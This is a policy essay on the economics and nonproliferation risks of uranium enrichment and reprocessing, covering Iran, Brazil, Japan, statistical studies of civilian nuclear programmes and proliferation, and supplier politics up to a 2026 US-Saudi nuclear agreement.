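A mid-sized plant can look competitive when supply is tight. In January 2008 the spot price (the price for one-off purchases) was $143 per SWU, so the 350,000 SWU plant would have undercut it. By March 2016 the spot price had dropped to $60, according to the World Nuclear Association. Operators can't easily wait out a slump, because centrifuges run continuously for about 25 years and are costly to stop and restart.

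Cost once kept nearly every country out of uranium enrichment. After the Second World War, the only practical method was gaseous diffusion, which pumps uranium gas through porous membranes. Krass recalls in *Uranium enrichment and nuclear weapon proliferation* that people thought such plants were so complex and costly that enrichment seemed unlikely to contribute much to the spread of weapons. Centrifuges use about a fiftieth of the electricity, and *Market Power Uranium Enrichment*, a Stanford paper, notes that they let newcomers build much smaller plants that are still competitive. Even so, Short and colleagues found that a plant needed a capacity of about 1.4 million SWU a year, enough for ten large reactors, to capture most of the economies of scale.

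Rothwell (2009) argues in *Market Power in Uranium Enrichment* that the four dominant firms benefit when their host governments discourage other countries from enriching. Importers have some reason to resent this. But firms sheltered from competition tend to charge more, which should make it easier for a new plant to match their prices. If a small plant still can't match them, the likely reasons are its size and, in some cases, other countries' refusal to sell it good machines.

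### Why a government might pay the extra cost

Enrichment makes up only about 5 percent of the cost of nuclear electricity. Paying $262 per SWU instead of $109 would raise the cost of the power by about 7 percent, or $21 million a year for the 1-gigawatt reactor. If electricity is worth $50 a megawatt-hour, the reactor would lose nearly $400 million of output in a year-long shutdown. A domestic plant would therefore recover its extra cost if it prevented one such shutdown about every 19 years. A government with unfriendly suppliers might well consider that worthwhile.

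In 1974 the United States dominated enrichment sales outside the Soviet bloc. That summer the US Atomic Energy Commission stopped taking new orders because it had committed the full capacity of its three plants. It left some foreign customers with only conditional contracts, although they had broken no rules. Brazil was one of them, and the next year it signed an agreement with West Germany that covered reactors, enrichment and reprocessing. Utilities later cancelled many of the reactors that the enrichment orders were meant to fuel, and the shortage became a surplus, but Brazil could not have counted on that in 1974.

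Iranian officials often cite Eurodif, an enrichment plant in France owned jointly by France, Italy, Spain, Belgium and Iran. Under the Shah, Iran lent $1 billion towards the project and expected a tenth of the output. After the 1979 revolution, the new government abandoned the Shah's reactor programme and stopped its payments. When it later asked for enriched uranium, France refused. The two governments settled their financial claims in 1991, but Iran never received any enriched uranium from Eurodif. France could fairly say that Iran had withdrawn first, but Iran had paid for part of the plant and could not make it supply uranium, because the foreign shareholders had no access to the technology.

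Western governments have made the supply argument themselves since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. *Western Reliance on Russian Fuel a Dangerous Game*, from the Washington think tank Third Way, warns that a halt in Russian exports would immediately leave the United States and the European Union short of fuel and put power plants at risk. Russia still supplied 26 percent of the SWU that American reactor owners bought in 2025, while plants in the United States supplied 23 percent. The American ban on Russian uranium allows waivers until 2028.

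The US government has announced $2.7 billion in contracts to expand domestic enrichment, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Uranium prices reach highest level since February 2024*. Urenco will add 2.1 million SWU of capacity in New Mexico but doesn't plan to start building the plant until 2029, according to Power Magazine's *America’s Only Commercial Uranium Enricher Is Privately Building a New Plant*. If the United States needs this long to replace a supplier, a small importer that relies on a single supplier has reason to worry about losing it.

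Enrichment is also a sensible stage to worry about because it has few sellers. In 2025, American reactor owners bought uranium from 11 sellers but enrichment from only four. The largest sources of uranium were Canada, Kazakhstan and Australia.

Even so, an enrichment plant that serves one reactor isn't necessarily the best protection. Urenco and Orano are adding capacity in large blocks and selling it to many customers, which gives importers more choice without each having to build a plant. A country can also store fuel. At average American prices for 2025, the uranium and enrichment for one spare reload would cost about $43 million, or about two years of the extra cost of running a small plant. Turning it into finished fuel would add to that. Fuel banks, which hold reserves for countries whose supply fails, offer further protection.

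In 2010 the International Peace Institute thought that the fuel market worked well and that suppliers rarely refused to deliver for political reasons. The break with Russia makes that view look too confident, although buyers have made most of the cuts in trade.

### Iran and its Russian fuel

Iran's power station at Bushehr has one working reactor of about 1 gigawatt. Russia built it, supplies its fuel and has agreed to take back the spent fuel. A plant sized for Bushehr would be close to the smallest and most expensive that Short and colleagues considered. In 2014 Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, said the country would eventually need 190,000 SWU a year, a plausible figure for Bushehr with some room for growth. The roughly 5,000 old centrifuges that the 2015 nuclear deal let Iran operate could provide only 3 or 4 percent of the enrichment Bushehr needs.

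Enrichment alone would not make Iran independent either. The reload in the example needs more than 180 tonnes of natural uranium, many times what Iran's mines have produced in a year. Iran would also have to manufacture fuel assemblies that fit a Russian reactor. If it bought more reactors from Russia, its demand for enrichment would grow, but Russia would presumably offer to supply their fuel too.

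Iran can point to two bad experiences besides Eurodif. In 2007 Russia held back Bushehr's first fuel for months during a payment dispute, delivering it only at the end of the year. In 2009 Iran was running short of fuel for a Tehran research reactor that makes medical isotopes using uranium enriched to just under 20 percent. Negotiators worked out a swap of Iran's low-enriched uranium for finished fuel, but it collapsed over the terms, and in 2010 Iran began enriching to that level itself. The research reactor is the more persuasive example, because no supplier was delivering the fuel and patients depended on the isotopes. But it justifies only making a small amount of fuel now and then, not building an industrial plant or enriching uranium to 60 percent.

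Iran's best economic argument for enrichment is that a country under sanctions could reasonably expect to lose its fuel supply more often than once in 19 years. But when the Security Council imposed sanctions in 2006, it exempted finished low-enriched fuel for reactors like Bushehr. The enrichment programme was also a main reason for the sanctions, so it has made the loss of supply it is meant to insure against more likely.

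### Brazil and Japan

Brazil has a better case for domestic enrichment than Iran because it already had more of the supply chain. Short and colleagues ranked its uranium resources sixth in the world, and it was making its own fuel pellets and assemblies. Enrichment was the main gap. They also found that Brazil and Argentina both started their enrichment projects to become self-sufficient after nuclear suppliers imposed restrictions in response to India's 1974 nuclear test.

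Brazil's demand for enrichment has been too small to justify a plant large enough to compete. In 2008 it had two power reactors and a third under construction, which together needed about 350,000 SWU a year. It was also discussing up to seven more by 2025, which would have justified such a plant. Short and colleagues correctly doubted that Brazil would build them, and even the third reactor is still unfinished. According to the World Nuclear Association, the first phase of the Resende project took from 2000 to 2023 and produced enough capacity for 70 percent of the needs of Angra 1, the smallest reactor. The second phase, planned to last until 2037, should cover all three.

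Brazil also wants a nuclear-powered navy. Short and colleagues observed that Brazil's agreements with other countries prohibit importing highly enriched uranium for this purpose, so it would have to enrich at home whatever the cost. That is a military reason for the technology, although propelling a submarine is not the same as making a weapon.

Japan is the only one of the three with enough reactors to support an efficient plant. The 1.5 million SWU a year planned for Rokkasho would fuel about 11 large reactors, and at that size costs should be reasonable. Japan imports nearly all its oil and gas and has almost no uranium of its own. It would still import these fuels if it enriched at home, but it could buy uranium from many countries without depending on a handful of enrichers.

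Japan Nuclear Fuel Limited, which runs the plant, has installed only about 75,000 SWU of capacity with its newer centrifuges since 2012, enough for roughly half of one large reactor. It has repeatedly delayed the rest. Japan has therefore had to rely mainly on foreign enrichment and existing stocks to fuel its working reactors. Its electricity supply has not depended on the plant so far, though the plant may still be worth having in a future crisis.

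### What an uneconomic plant says about intent

Judged by current prices, Iran, Brazil and Japan could all have saved money by buying enrichment abroad. Of the three, only Iran has been found in breach of its safeguards obligations. Argentina's enrichment had even less to do with fuel. Short and colleagues report that Argentina revived an old diffusion plant with the stated purpose of preserving its right to enrich. The plant stopped again in 2018 without having met any commercial need.

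An uneconomic enrichment plant is weak evidence that a government wants nuclear weapons, because governments also build such plants for prestige, to train engineers, or to have something to trade in negotiations. A government may also want latent capability, the ability to make nuclear weapons fairly quickly without having decided to do so. Analysts can't determine from cost figures which of these motives a government has, but they can use the figures to rule out the claim that the plant saves money. The government then has to justify the extra cost on other grounds.

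Governments sometimes justify domestic enrichment on openly military grounds. The US Energy Department has proposed a small enrichment plant for national security purposes. The Arms Control Association's *No Rush to Enrich* reports that the plant could cost $10 billion or more and argues that Urenco could supply some of the material much more cheaply. The United States already has nuclear weapons, so the extra spending is not evidence of a hidden ambition to acquire them. The same explanation would need much closer examination if it came from a state that had promised never to make nuclear weapons.

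Other evidence is more useful than cost for judging whether an enrichment program is civilian. Brazil has tied each phase of its Resende enrichment plant to the needs of particular reactors. Iran built its Natanz enrichment plant in secret, until an opposition group exposed it in 2002, and later accumulated uranium enriched to 60 percent, which its Bushehr reactor cannot use. Those facts would count against Iran even if its centrifuges were cheap. A profitable plant can also be used for weapons, and one large enough to compete on price has far more capacity to divert than a small plant that loses money.

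## How often has civilian fuel technology led to weapons?

In 1976 the American nuclear strategist Albert Wohlstetter warned that many countries would soon be able to come within hours of having a bomb without plainly breaking any agreement. Sokolski (2010) reprinted his article, *Spreading the Bomb without Quite Breaking the Rules*, in *Reviewing the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty*. The article deals mainly with plutonium. Inspectors look for diversion, but a state that separates plutonium for reactor fuel and stores it under inspection has diverted nothing. If it later decides to make a weapon, it already has the ingredient that is hardest to get, and inspectors may have no time to warn anyone.

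Wohlstetter thought that a state with no weapons but a store of separated plutonium could be closer to exploding a bomb than the United States was in the spring of 1947. America's plutonium bombs were then stored in crates as kits of parts. A skilled team would have needed several days to assemble one, and the country had no such team. Other governments still regarded the United States as the world's nuclear power.

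He did not expect every such state to build a weapon. Earlier forecasters had wrongly assumed that countries able to make bombs would make them, because they ignored political will. He argued that civilian programmes cut the time and cost of building a weapon once a state decides to do so. Since 1976 many countries have gained that ability, and few have used it.

### From a declared plant to latent capability

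How much time and money a country needs to make a weapon depends on the form of its plutonium. Spent fuel is only about 0.7 percent plutonium, and workers have to handle it by remote control behind six or seven feet of shielding. Wohlstetter estimated that a plant to extract the plutonium would cost $75 million to $100 million in 1976 prices. Fresh mixed-oxide fuel, a blend of plutonium and uranium, is about 4.5 percent plutonium and far less radioactive, so a laboratory costing $235,000 could extract 5 kilograms a day. A country that already has separated plutonium only has to turn it into metal, which would take no more than a week in a facility costing about $1.4 million.

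A government can move closer to a nuclear weapon through decisions that are each lawful. It can train nuclear engineers, build a reactor, cite the reactor's fuel needs to justify a reprocessing plant, and let the plutonium accumulate. Its scientists can also study bomb design and test the non-nuclear parts, which the cooperation agreements of the 1970s did not forbid. An NPT member would risk breaching Article II if it made parts usable only in a nuclear explosive. On the enrichment route, a stock of enriched uranium and working centrifuges take the place of the stored plutonium.

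The nuclear industry replied that plutonium from a normally operated power reactor was almost useless for weapons. The longer fuel stays in a reactor, the more plutonium-240 it contains, and this isotope can start the chain reaction too early and weaken the explosion. In response, Wohlstetter cited a 1945 memorandum by Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the wartime bomb laboratory. Oppenheimer gave the Nagasaki design a 12 percent chance of a weaker explosion than intended, but he expected a yield of at least about 1 kiloton (1,000 tons of TNT) unless a component failed. Extra plutonium-240 makes an early chain reaction more likely but doesn't lower that minimum much. The area destroyed by the blast is proportional to the two-thirds power of the yield, so a 1-kiloton bomb still destroys a quarter of the area that an 8-kiloton bomb would.

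### India's reactor for peaceful use

Canada supplied India with a research reactor, CIRUS, and the United States supplied heavy water to run it. India promised to use both peacefully. It extracted plutonium from the reactor's fuel in its own reprocessing plant, and in May 1974 it used the plutonium in what it called a peaceful nuclear explosive. Miller (2017) notes in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* that India had justified its fuel-cycle plants by citing its energy programme. By 1974 the United States alone had also trained 1,100 Indian nuclear physicists and engineers.

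India had not joined the NPT, so it was not bound by the treaty's ban on nuclear explosives or its safeguards requirement. Its obligations came from its agreements with its two suppliers, Canada and the United States. Both had said for years that no nuclear explosive could count as peaceful under such agreements, but they had not gotten India to sign that interpretation. According to Wohlstetter, American officials maintained after the test that India had violated only Canada's interpretation, and they tried hard to hide the use of American heavy water.

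Civilian aid gave India the means to build a bomb. Its motive came from other sources, including its defeat by China in a 1962 border war and China's first bomb test two years later. India faced light penalties. Supplier countries tightened their export rules, but the United States waived its own sanctions when other foreign-policy aims took priority.

### Japan's plutonium stock

Japan has far more separated plutonium than India needed for a weapon, but has not built one. About a fifth of its 44.4 tonnes is in Japan, and that fifth equals roughly 1,100 IAEA significant quantities. Other governments helped Japan acquire both the material and the technology. France sold it a reprocessing plant, and the United States had authorised its own companies to sell one. Between 1968 and 1976, the United States also exported 104 kilograms of separated plutonium and 697 kilograms of highly enriched uranium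 to Japan for research.

Unlike India, Japan belongs to the NPT, which it ratified in 1976. It has also accepted the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and wider access. Neither agreement limits how much plutonium a country may own, so Japan's stock is legal.

The accounting cannot be exact even when a country cooperates. Sokolski points to weapon-usable material that accountants could not trace in Japan and Britain. Some discrepancy is normal in a plant that dissolves tonnes of fuel and measures what comes out. Japan's planned reprocessing plant would separate about 8 tonnes of plutonium a year if it handled its full 800 tonnes of spent fuel. A 1 percent measuring error would then amount to 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. Wohlstetter worried less about such losses than about the legal stockpile.

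Japan has several reasons to stop short of a weapon, including American military protection and strong public opposition. Miller adds that the leaders of its nuclear industry need foreign uranium and trade, and would probably lose both if Japan began a weapons programme. After North Korea's nuclear test in 2006, Japanese industry officials opposed even discussing a bomb, because it could endanger their reprocessing plans. The reprocessing plant gives Japan a latent weapons capability, but it has also created a domestic lobby against building a weapon.

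### Iran's path to 60 percent

Iran ratified the NPT in 1970 and began building the Bushehr power station in 1975. Construction stopped during the war with Iraq in the 1980s, and Miller dates the start of Iran's weapons programme to that war. Iran had no working power station at the time, so the weapons programme did not grow out of one. Iran first tried to hide its enrichment plants, then publicly justified them as a source of civilian fuel.

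In 2009, seven years after the exposure of Natanz, the United States, Britain and France revealed a second enrichment plant at Fordow, under a mountain near Qom. Iran had designed it for about 3,000 centrifuges. With the old machines Iran was then using, the plant could have met only about 2 percent of the Bushehr reactor's fuel needs, which made it hard to believe that Iran had built it to make reactor fuel. American intelligence agencies had judged in 2007 that Iran had stopped its organised weapons work in 2003, but the enrichment programme continued.

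The 2015 nuclear deal reversed much of Iran's progress. Iran shipped out most of its enriched uranium, capped further enrichment and accepted the Additional Protocol provisionally. The United States left the deal in 2018. Iran began exceeding the limits in 2019 and started enriching to 60 percent in April 2021.

By June 2025, Iran had little enrichment work left to reach weapons-grade uranium. By the separative work formula, a plant that enriches 60 percent uranium to 90 percent and leaves 20 percent uranium-235 in the tails needs 48.6 kilograms of feed and about 62 SWU to produce one significant quantity, compared with 5,800 SWU for a plant that starts from natural uranium. The 440.9 kilograms of 60 percent uranium that Iran held were enough for nine significant quantities. On paper, 3,000 old centrifuges could produce each one in seven to nine days, but operators would also need time to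 re-pipe them, and Iran would still have to make a weapon from the product.

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board again found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. Israel attacked the next day, and American aircraft bombed Fordow, Natanz and a nuclear site at Isfahan on 22 June. Iran then suspended cooperation with the agency, and inspectors could no longer verify the location of its uranium enriched to 60 percent. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026.

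The war has not settled what happens to Iran's enriched uranium. In November the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council repeated that the country would not send the material abroad under any deal with Washington, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*. Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) reported that lawmakers were by then debating a change of nuclear doctrine and withdrawal from the NPT.

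Apart from the disputed Security Council order, Iran had the same basic treaty duties as Japan, but it hid work it had to declare. Carl Robichaud, who runs a grant programme on nuclear weapons, argues in the magazine Asterisk that Iran might already have succeeded if it had put off its weapons work. An NPT member can lawfully come, in his words, "a screw's turn from assembling a weapon". But waiting might not have been enough, because other governments look closely at any enrichment plant in a country with only one reactor to fuel.

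### Counting the countries

The political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Benjamin Tkach compiled a dataset of countries with latent capability, identified by their enrichment and reprocessing facilities. According to Miller, it contains 21 countries that developed such facilities without acquiring nuclear weapons, 15 of which also had nuclear energy programmes. Four other countries (France, India, Pakistan and South Africa) acquired weapons while they had energy programmes. So 19 countries have combined a power programme with fuel technology since the first power reactor started in 1954, and about one in five of them built a bomb. The count excludes the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, which had weapons before they had power reactors, and China, Israel and North Korea, which made weapons without an energy programme.

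India, Pakistan and South Africa cited energy to justify the plants that produced their bomb material. France chose a reactor design that could make both electricity and weapon-grade plutonium.

Counting only finished bombs understates how many of the 19 countries wanted one. Argentina, Brazil, Iran, South Korea and Taiwan also took important steps towards a weapon, according to political scientist Christopher Way's classification, which Miller uses. They bring the total to nine of the 19, although scholars dispute whether Argentina ever intended to build a bomb. Some governments may also have sought fuel technology because they wanted a weapon. France, South Africa, South Korea and Taiwan started their weapons programmes before they began building power reactors.

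### Two statistical studies

Counts like these do not show whether civilian technology makes weapons more likely. Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, tested this using more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. He found that countries receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to start weapons programmes and to complete them, especially if they faced security threats. The pattern held even for help that suppliers considered harmless, such as training scientists or providing research reactors. He concluded that every form of nuclear assistance carries some risk of proliferation.

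Miller asked instead whether nuclear energy programmes have this effect. For every country in each year from 1954 to 2000, about 6,200 observations, he recorded whether it had a power reactor and whether it began pursuing nuclear weapons a year later. He counted a country as pursuing weapons if it took a serious step, such as making a cabinet-level decision or developing technology with no other use. He then compared how weapons programmes fared in countries with and without energy programmes. The table gives his main results. Except in the first row, a reactor under construction counts as an energy programme.

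| | With energy programme | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Annual chance of starting to pursue weapons (operating reactors only) | 0.17% | 0.25% |
| Annual chance of starting to pursue weapons | 0.51% | 0.20% |
| Weapons programmes that succeeded | 4 of 9 | 3 of 8 |
| US intelligence assessments that underestimated a weapons programme | 14.8% | 51.5% |
| US intelligence assessments that overestimated one | 48.1% | 15.2% |
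| Years of weapons pursuit in which the US imposed sanctions | 29% | 8.9% |

At the rates in the second row, about 14 percent of countries with energy programmes would start pursuing weapons over 30 years, compared with 6 percent of the others. But a gap that large would appear about one time in ten even if energy programmes made no difference. The gap also shrinks once the calculation allows for wealth and industrial capacity, because rich industrial countries are better able to build both reactors and bombs. The odds of pursuit are then 1.4 times as high with an energy programme, while industrial capacity multiplies them by about seven. Miller ran nine versions of this analysis. Seven gave negative estimates, and none found an effect statistically distinguishable from zero.

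The percentages imply only about 15 decisions to pursue weapons in the whole period, four of them by countries with a reactor running or under construction. One doubtful case can therefore change the results. When Miller dropped Iran, whose reactor project was dormant when its weapons programme began, the only near-significant result disappeared. North Korea similarly affects the success rates. If it is counted as having an energy programme, 50 percent of weapons programmes in countries with energy programmes succeeded, compared with 28.5 percent in countries without them. Miller's data are evidence against a large effect, but they include too few cases to show that there is none.

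### Why Fuhrmann and Miller disagree

The two studies measure different things. An agreement can cover training, research or a reactor that nobody ever builds, while Miller counts a country only once it has begun building a power reactor. By his count, 24 countries signed agreements related to nuclear power but never started building. They include Australia, Egypt, Iraq, Libya and Syria, which all pursued nuclear weapons. Such countries can strengthen the link between civilian nuclear help and weapons in a study of agreements, but they weaken it in a study of power reactors because they sought weapons without an energy programme.

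India's bomb also shows why the choice matters. Its plutonium came from a research reactor, and Fuhrmann includes assistance with such reactors while Miller deliberately leaves it out. Miller still counts India as having an energy programme because it was building power reactors at the time, but those reactors did not supply the bomb's plutonium.

Both findings could be true. Small-scale help spreads skills, and the recipient loses little if the supplier withdraws it. A large power programme also spreads skills, but it draws the attention of intelligence agencies and gives a country more to lose. Miller suggests this explanation.

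Neither study isolates the effect of enrichment or reprocessing, the technologies that states cite Article IV to defend. Matthew Kroenig, who replied to Fuhrmann in Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues' *Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2010), came closer in separate research. He found that countries were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons if they had received "sensitive assistance", meaning enrichment technology, reprocessing technology or bomb designs. A government could therefore accept Miller's finding about reactors and still object to selling any country an enrichment or reprocessing plant.

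All these results may be biased because governments choose whether to seek nuclear technology. A country that already wants a bomb has a reason to sign cooperation agreements, which would produce Fuhrmann's pattern even if the agreements changed nobody's intentions. The bias could also favour Miller's conclusion if suppliers refused reactors to the countries they trusted least. He found that the United States had tried to stop reactor projects in Libya and Iran and succeeded only in Libya. Both countries already had weapons programmes, so he doubts that such refusals explain much of his result. He can't rule out that countries with power reactors wanted weapons less for reasons missing from the data.

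Researchers also have to decide when a secret programme began. Montgomery and Sagan (2009), in *The Perils of Predicting Proliferation*, complain that studies of this kind rarely test their findings against alternative dates and overlook motives such as prestige and bureaucratic power. Miller did rerun his analysis with two other scholars' lists of weapons programmes and got similar results, but recoding cannot increase the number of cases.

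### Dependence on foreign fuel

If civilian technology makes a bomb easier to build, something else must have held most countries back. Miller points to the threat of losing nuclear imports. In the late 1940s, Swedish planners meant to generate electricity and obtain plutonium for weapons as a by-product. But Sweden's reactors used American heavy water, and its programme was too small to justify a reprocessing plant on commercial grounds before 1975. By 1963 officials had concluded that reactors using American enriched uranium would be cheaper, but this fuel was subject to inspections. Sweden had other reasons not to build a bomb, but its civilian programme had made it dependent on the United States, which opposed a Swedish bomb.

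Taiwan faced the choice more directly. At a 1977 meeting on American demands, most officials said Taiwan had to accept them because nuclear stations would soon produce half of its electricity and the United States controlled the fuel. South Korea gave up its weapons programme under similar pressure. In both cases Washington also threatened to withdraw military protection, so the fuel threat alone does not explain either outcome.

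This restraint works only while a country needs foreign fuel. A country that enriches its own uranium and makes its own fuel rods could keep its reactors running through an embargo, which is what supporters of domestic enrichment want. That independence also weakens one of the main pressures against building a bomb. The reassuring record Miller describes comes largely from countries that still relied on imports, so it is less reassuring about states that want the whole fuel cycle.

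The other restraint in Miller's account is closer attention from foreign intelligence agencies. In his figures, drawn from 60 declassified American assessments of 15 countries, the agencies were more suspicious of countries with energy programmes but not much more accurate. They were right about 37 percent of the time when a country had an energy programme and 33 percent when it did not. Suspicion may still discourage a government from using a power programme as cover, but some governments have worked on weapons in secret without one. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq acquired enrichment technology largely unnoticed. In 1983 the CIA judged that an Iraqi bomb would depend on a foreign supplier providing a large reactor.

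### Latent capability as leverage

A state can also gain leverage from its fuel technology without building a weapon. Tristan Volpe's *Leveraging Latency* (2023) examines governments that threaten to build a bomb to win concessions. Such a government has to convince others that it could carry out the threat and that it will hold back if it gets what it wants. More advanced technology makes the threat more credible but the promise of restraint harder to believe. Volpe finds that a state's bargaining position is strongest around the point where it becomes able to produce weapon material, and that moving closer to a bomb seldom improves it.

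In a later book, *Influence Without Arms* (2024), Fuhrmann finds that latent capability can deter attacks and increase a country's influence, but that it can also provoke conflict and arms races.

In 2015 Iran agreed to limit a programme that could already enrich uranium to 20 percent, in exchange for relief from sanctions. Ten years later it had done about 99 percent of the enrichment work needed for weapon-grade uranium, and it suffered two military attacks in nine months. Israel and the United States had other quarrels with Iran, so its uranium stockpile may not fully explain the attacks, but it did not prevent them. Japan has been able to produce weapon material for decades without facing such a threat. It has kept its plutonium under inspection, and its main ally, the United States, has done more than any other country to stop others from getting the bomb.

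## Why do nuclear suppliers give way on enrichment?

The United States has tried for fifty years to stop enrichment and reprocessing plants from spreading. In July 2026 it signed an agreement that could lead to an enrichment plant in Saudi Arabia, which has no power reactors. Other suppliers made similar concessions in the 1970s, usually to customers who were also expected to buy reactors.

### What a reactor order is worth

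Few countries order reactors from abroad, and each order is large. *The US-Saudi nuclear deal isn't dead* (Squassoni, 2026) puts the sale of a handful of reactors to Saudi Arabia at $40 billion to $60 billion. Several companies usually compete, so the buyer can ask each to add to its offer, and a government that wants an enrichment plant can make one part of the bargain.

Allowing a customer to enrich uranium costs the supplier country comparatively little. The customer stops buying enrichment abroad, but at average American prices for 2025 those purchases are worth only about $15 million a year for a 1-gigawatt reactor. Over 60 years, five such reactors would bring in about $4.5 billion, roughly a tenth of the price of the reactors. The reactor builder may not bear that loss. Westinghouse, the American company that hopes to build in Saudi Arabia, does not enrich uranium. Russia's state company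 Rosatom both builds reactors and enriches uranium, and according to the Arms Control Association (2026), Rosatom prefers reactor contracts that include fuel for the life of the plant. Russia therefore has a commercial reason to refuse that Westinghouse lacks.

A supplier that agrees to a new enrichment plant gets the whole order, while the danger falls on every country within reach of a future bomb. If all the suppliers refused, none would lose the order to a rival. But each has a reason to agree, and each can argue that a rival will if it doesn't.

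### Three sales in the 1970s

When West Germany made its 1975 agreement with Brazil, Westinghouse was already building Brazil's first power reactor. But Washington would not sell enrichment or reprocessing technology, and it had just stopped guaranteeing fuel to new customers. West Germany offered up to eight reactors of about 1.3 gigawatts each, along with an enrichment plant and a pilot reprocessing plant. The Dutch, who were partners in Urenco, would not let Urenco's centrifuge technology go to Brazil, so the Germans offered the jet nozzle instead. It separates isotopes by blowing uranium gas around a tight curve and uses far more electricity than centrifuges.

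In 1977 President Jimmy Carter's administration pressed West Germany and Brazil to drop the enrichment and reprocessing plants from their deal. They refused, although West Germany announced that it would license no more exports of reprocessing technology. Brazil still got little of what it had bargained for. It has finished only one of the eight reactors, and that one began supplying power in 2000. The jet-nozzle enrichment process never worked on an industrial scale, and nobody built the reprocessing plant. The Resende enrichment plant uses centrifuges that Brazil's navy developed separately and in secret.

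France contracted in 1974 to sell Pakistan a reprocessing plant at Chashma, although Pakistan had only one small power reactor. Under American pressure, France later proposed redesigning the plant to produce a mixture of uranium and plutonium instead of pure plutonium. Pakistan refused, and France withdrew in 1978. By then French engineers had handed over most of the drawings, and Pakistan had started a centrifuge programme with designs that the engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan had taken from Urenco's Dutch operations. Pakistan used enriched uranium for its first bombs.

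South Korea agreed to buy a French reprocessing plant in 1975 and cancelled the purchase early the next year. The United States had threatened to block financing for South Korea's second power reactor, and Canada had held back the sale of another. South Korea wanted those reactors more than the reprocessing plant. It later bought two French reactors, so France still won a large order.

A buyer with a reactor programme has leverage when suppliers compete, but is vulnerable when they act together. American pressure worked quickly on South Korea, which depended on Washington for reactors, loans and military protection. It worked slowly on France and hardly at all on West Germany and Brazil. Poor technology and a shortage of money did more than American pressure to limit their nuclear deal.

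### The Nuclear Suppliers Group's conditions

The main suppliers began meeting in London in 1975 to agree on common rules. India's nuclear test the year before and the German and French sales gave the talks some urgency. The group, which became the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), published its first guidelines in 1978. These called for restraint in transferring sensitive technology but did not forbid it. The NSG now has 48 members, decides by consensus and cannot enforce its decisions.

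After inspectors uncovered secret nuclear work in Iran and Libya in 2003 and 2004, the United States asked the Nuclear Suppliers Group to ban enrichment and reprocessing transfers to any country that did not already have the technology. Nephew (2026) recalls in *Parsing Trump’s Decision to (Maybe) Give Uranium Enrichment to Saudi Arabia* that the members would accept only a list of criteria for such transfers. Agreeing on the list took seven years, according to World Politics Review's *NSG’s India Waiver Highlights Flawed U.S. Approach*. Hibbs (2011) describes the outcome in *New Global Rules for Sensitive Nuclear Trade* as a compromise with states that feared discrimination by the few countries doing nearly all the world's commercial fuel processing.

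Under the 2011 guidelines, a supplier should authorise an enrichment or reprocessing transfer only if the recipient belongs to the NPT, complies with its safeguards agreement and has effective export controls. The supplier should try to transfer plants in a form the recipient cannot copy, and the recipient should not enrich above 20 percent without the supplier's consent. The recipient should also have the Additional Protocol in force. Until it does, it must apply "appropriate safeguards agreements in cooperation with the IAEA", including a regional accounting arrangement. The members wrote that alternative with Brazil and Argentina in mind, because they inspect each other's plants through a joint agency.

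Members have bent the group's rules before. Russia exported nuclear equipment to India, and China to Pakistan, although neither country had the full safeguards the guidelines required (Carnegie Endowment, 2017). In 2008 the United States persuaded the group to exempt India from that requirement. No member has used the 2011 criteria to justify a new enrichment plant in a country without the technology, so the Saudi deal could become the first serious test of those criteria.

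### The gold standard

Washington failed to get a ban from the NSG, then tried to get one from individual customers. American companies need a nuclear cooperation agreement, called a 123 agreement after Section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act, before they can export reactors. The law requires IAEA safeguards and gives the United States a veto over enriching or reprocessing any material it supplies, but it does not require the customer to give up the technology altogether.

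The United Arab Emirates voluntarily renounced enrichment and reprocessing in 2009 and accepted the Additional Protocol, terms that became known as the gold standard. It also secured the right to renegotiate if the United States gave another country in the region a better deal. Although Washington had obtained its model agreement, the Emirates then gave the main contract for four reactors to a South Korean consortium, with Westinghouse as a subcontractor.

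Menton (2026), in *Is the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Moving From the Gold Standard*, counts 26 American agreements in force, of which only those with the Emirates and Taiwan meet the gold standard. Vietnam refused its restrictions, and the Obama administration began to judge each customer separately. Nephew, who has held several US government posts, thinks this left customers unsure of the criteria and looked like discrimination to Saudi Arabia. Russia and China won reactor contracts without asking for these restrictions. Their generous financing probably explains part of that success, so stricter American conditions may have lost the industry fewer sales than it believes.

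### What the Saudi agreement permits

In 2017 Saudi Arabia approved a plan to build two large reactors and explore the fuel cycle. It has asked for bids from Rosatom, China National Nuclear Corporation, France's EDF and South Korea's KEPCO to build two 1.4-gigawatt reactors at Duwaiheen, near the borders with Qatar and the Emirates. No American company is on the list. In 2023 the energy minister, Prince Abdulaziz bin Salman, said the kingdom wanted the entire fuel cycle, for its own use and for export.

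The fuel argument for a Saudi plant is weak. The two reactors would need less than 400,000 SWU a year, far below the scale at which enrichment becomes economical. The kingdom also lacks an obvious supply of its own uranium, since a joint publication of the IAEA and the Nuclear Energy Agency describes its known ore as "severely uneconomic" to mine. But Saudi Arabia could make enrichment a condition of choosing American reactors, and it kept that demand through more than a decade of talks. Squassoni reports that the Biden administration had also included some form of enrichment in its offer, tied to Saudi recognition of Israel.

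The two energy ministers signed the agreement on 20 and 22 July 2026, and the administration sent it to Congress on 24 August. According to the Arms Control Association, which reviewed the documents, a two-year Joint Enrichment and Conversion Study begins as soon as the agreement takes effect. It will examine the commercial case for enrichment in both countries, possible technologies, and the risk that those technologies could help someone make weapons. Afterwards the two governments may agree in writing to enrichment in Saudi Arabia, at first to no more than 5 percent uranium-235. They could raise the limit to 20 percent after a second study, which would cover HALEU, the more highly enriched fuel that some small reactors need.

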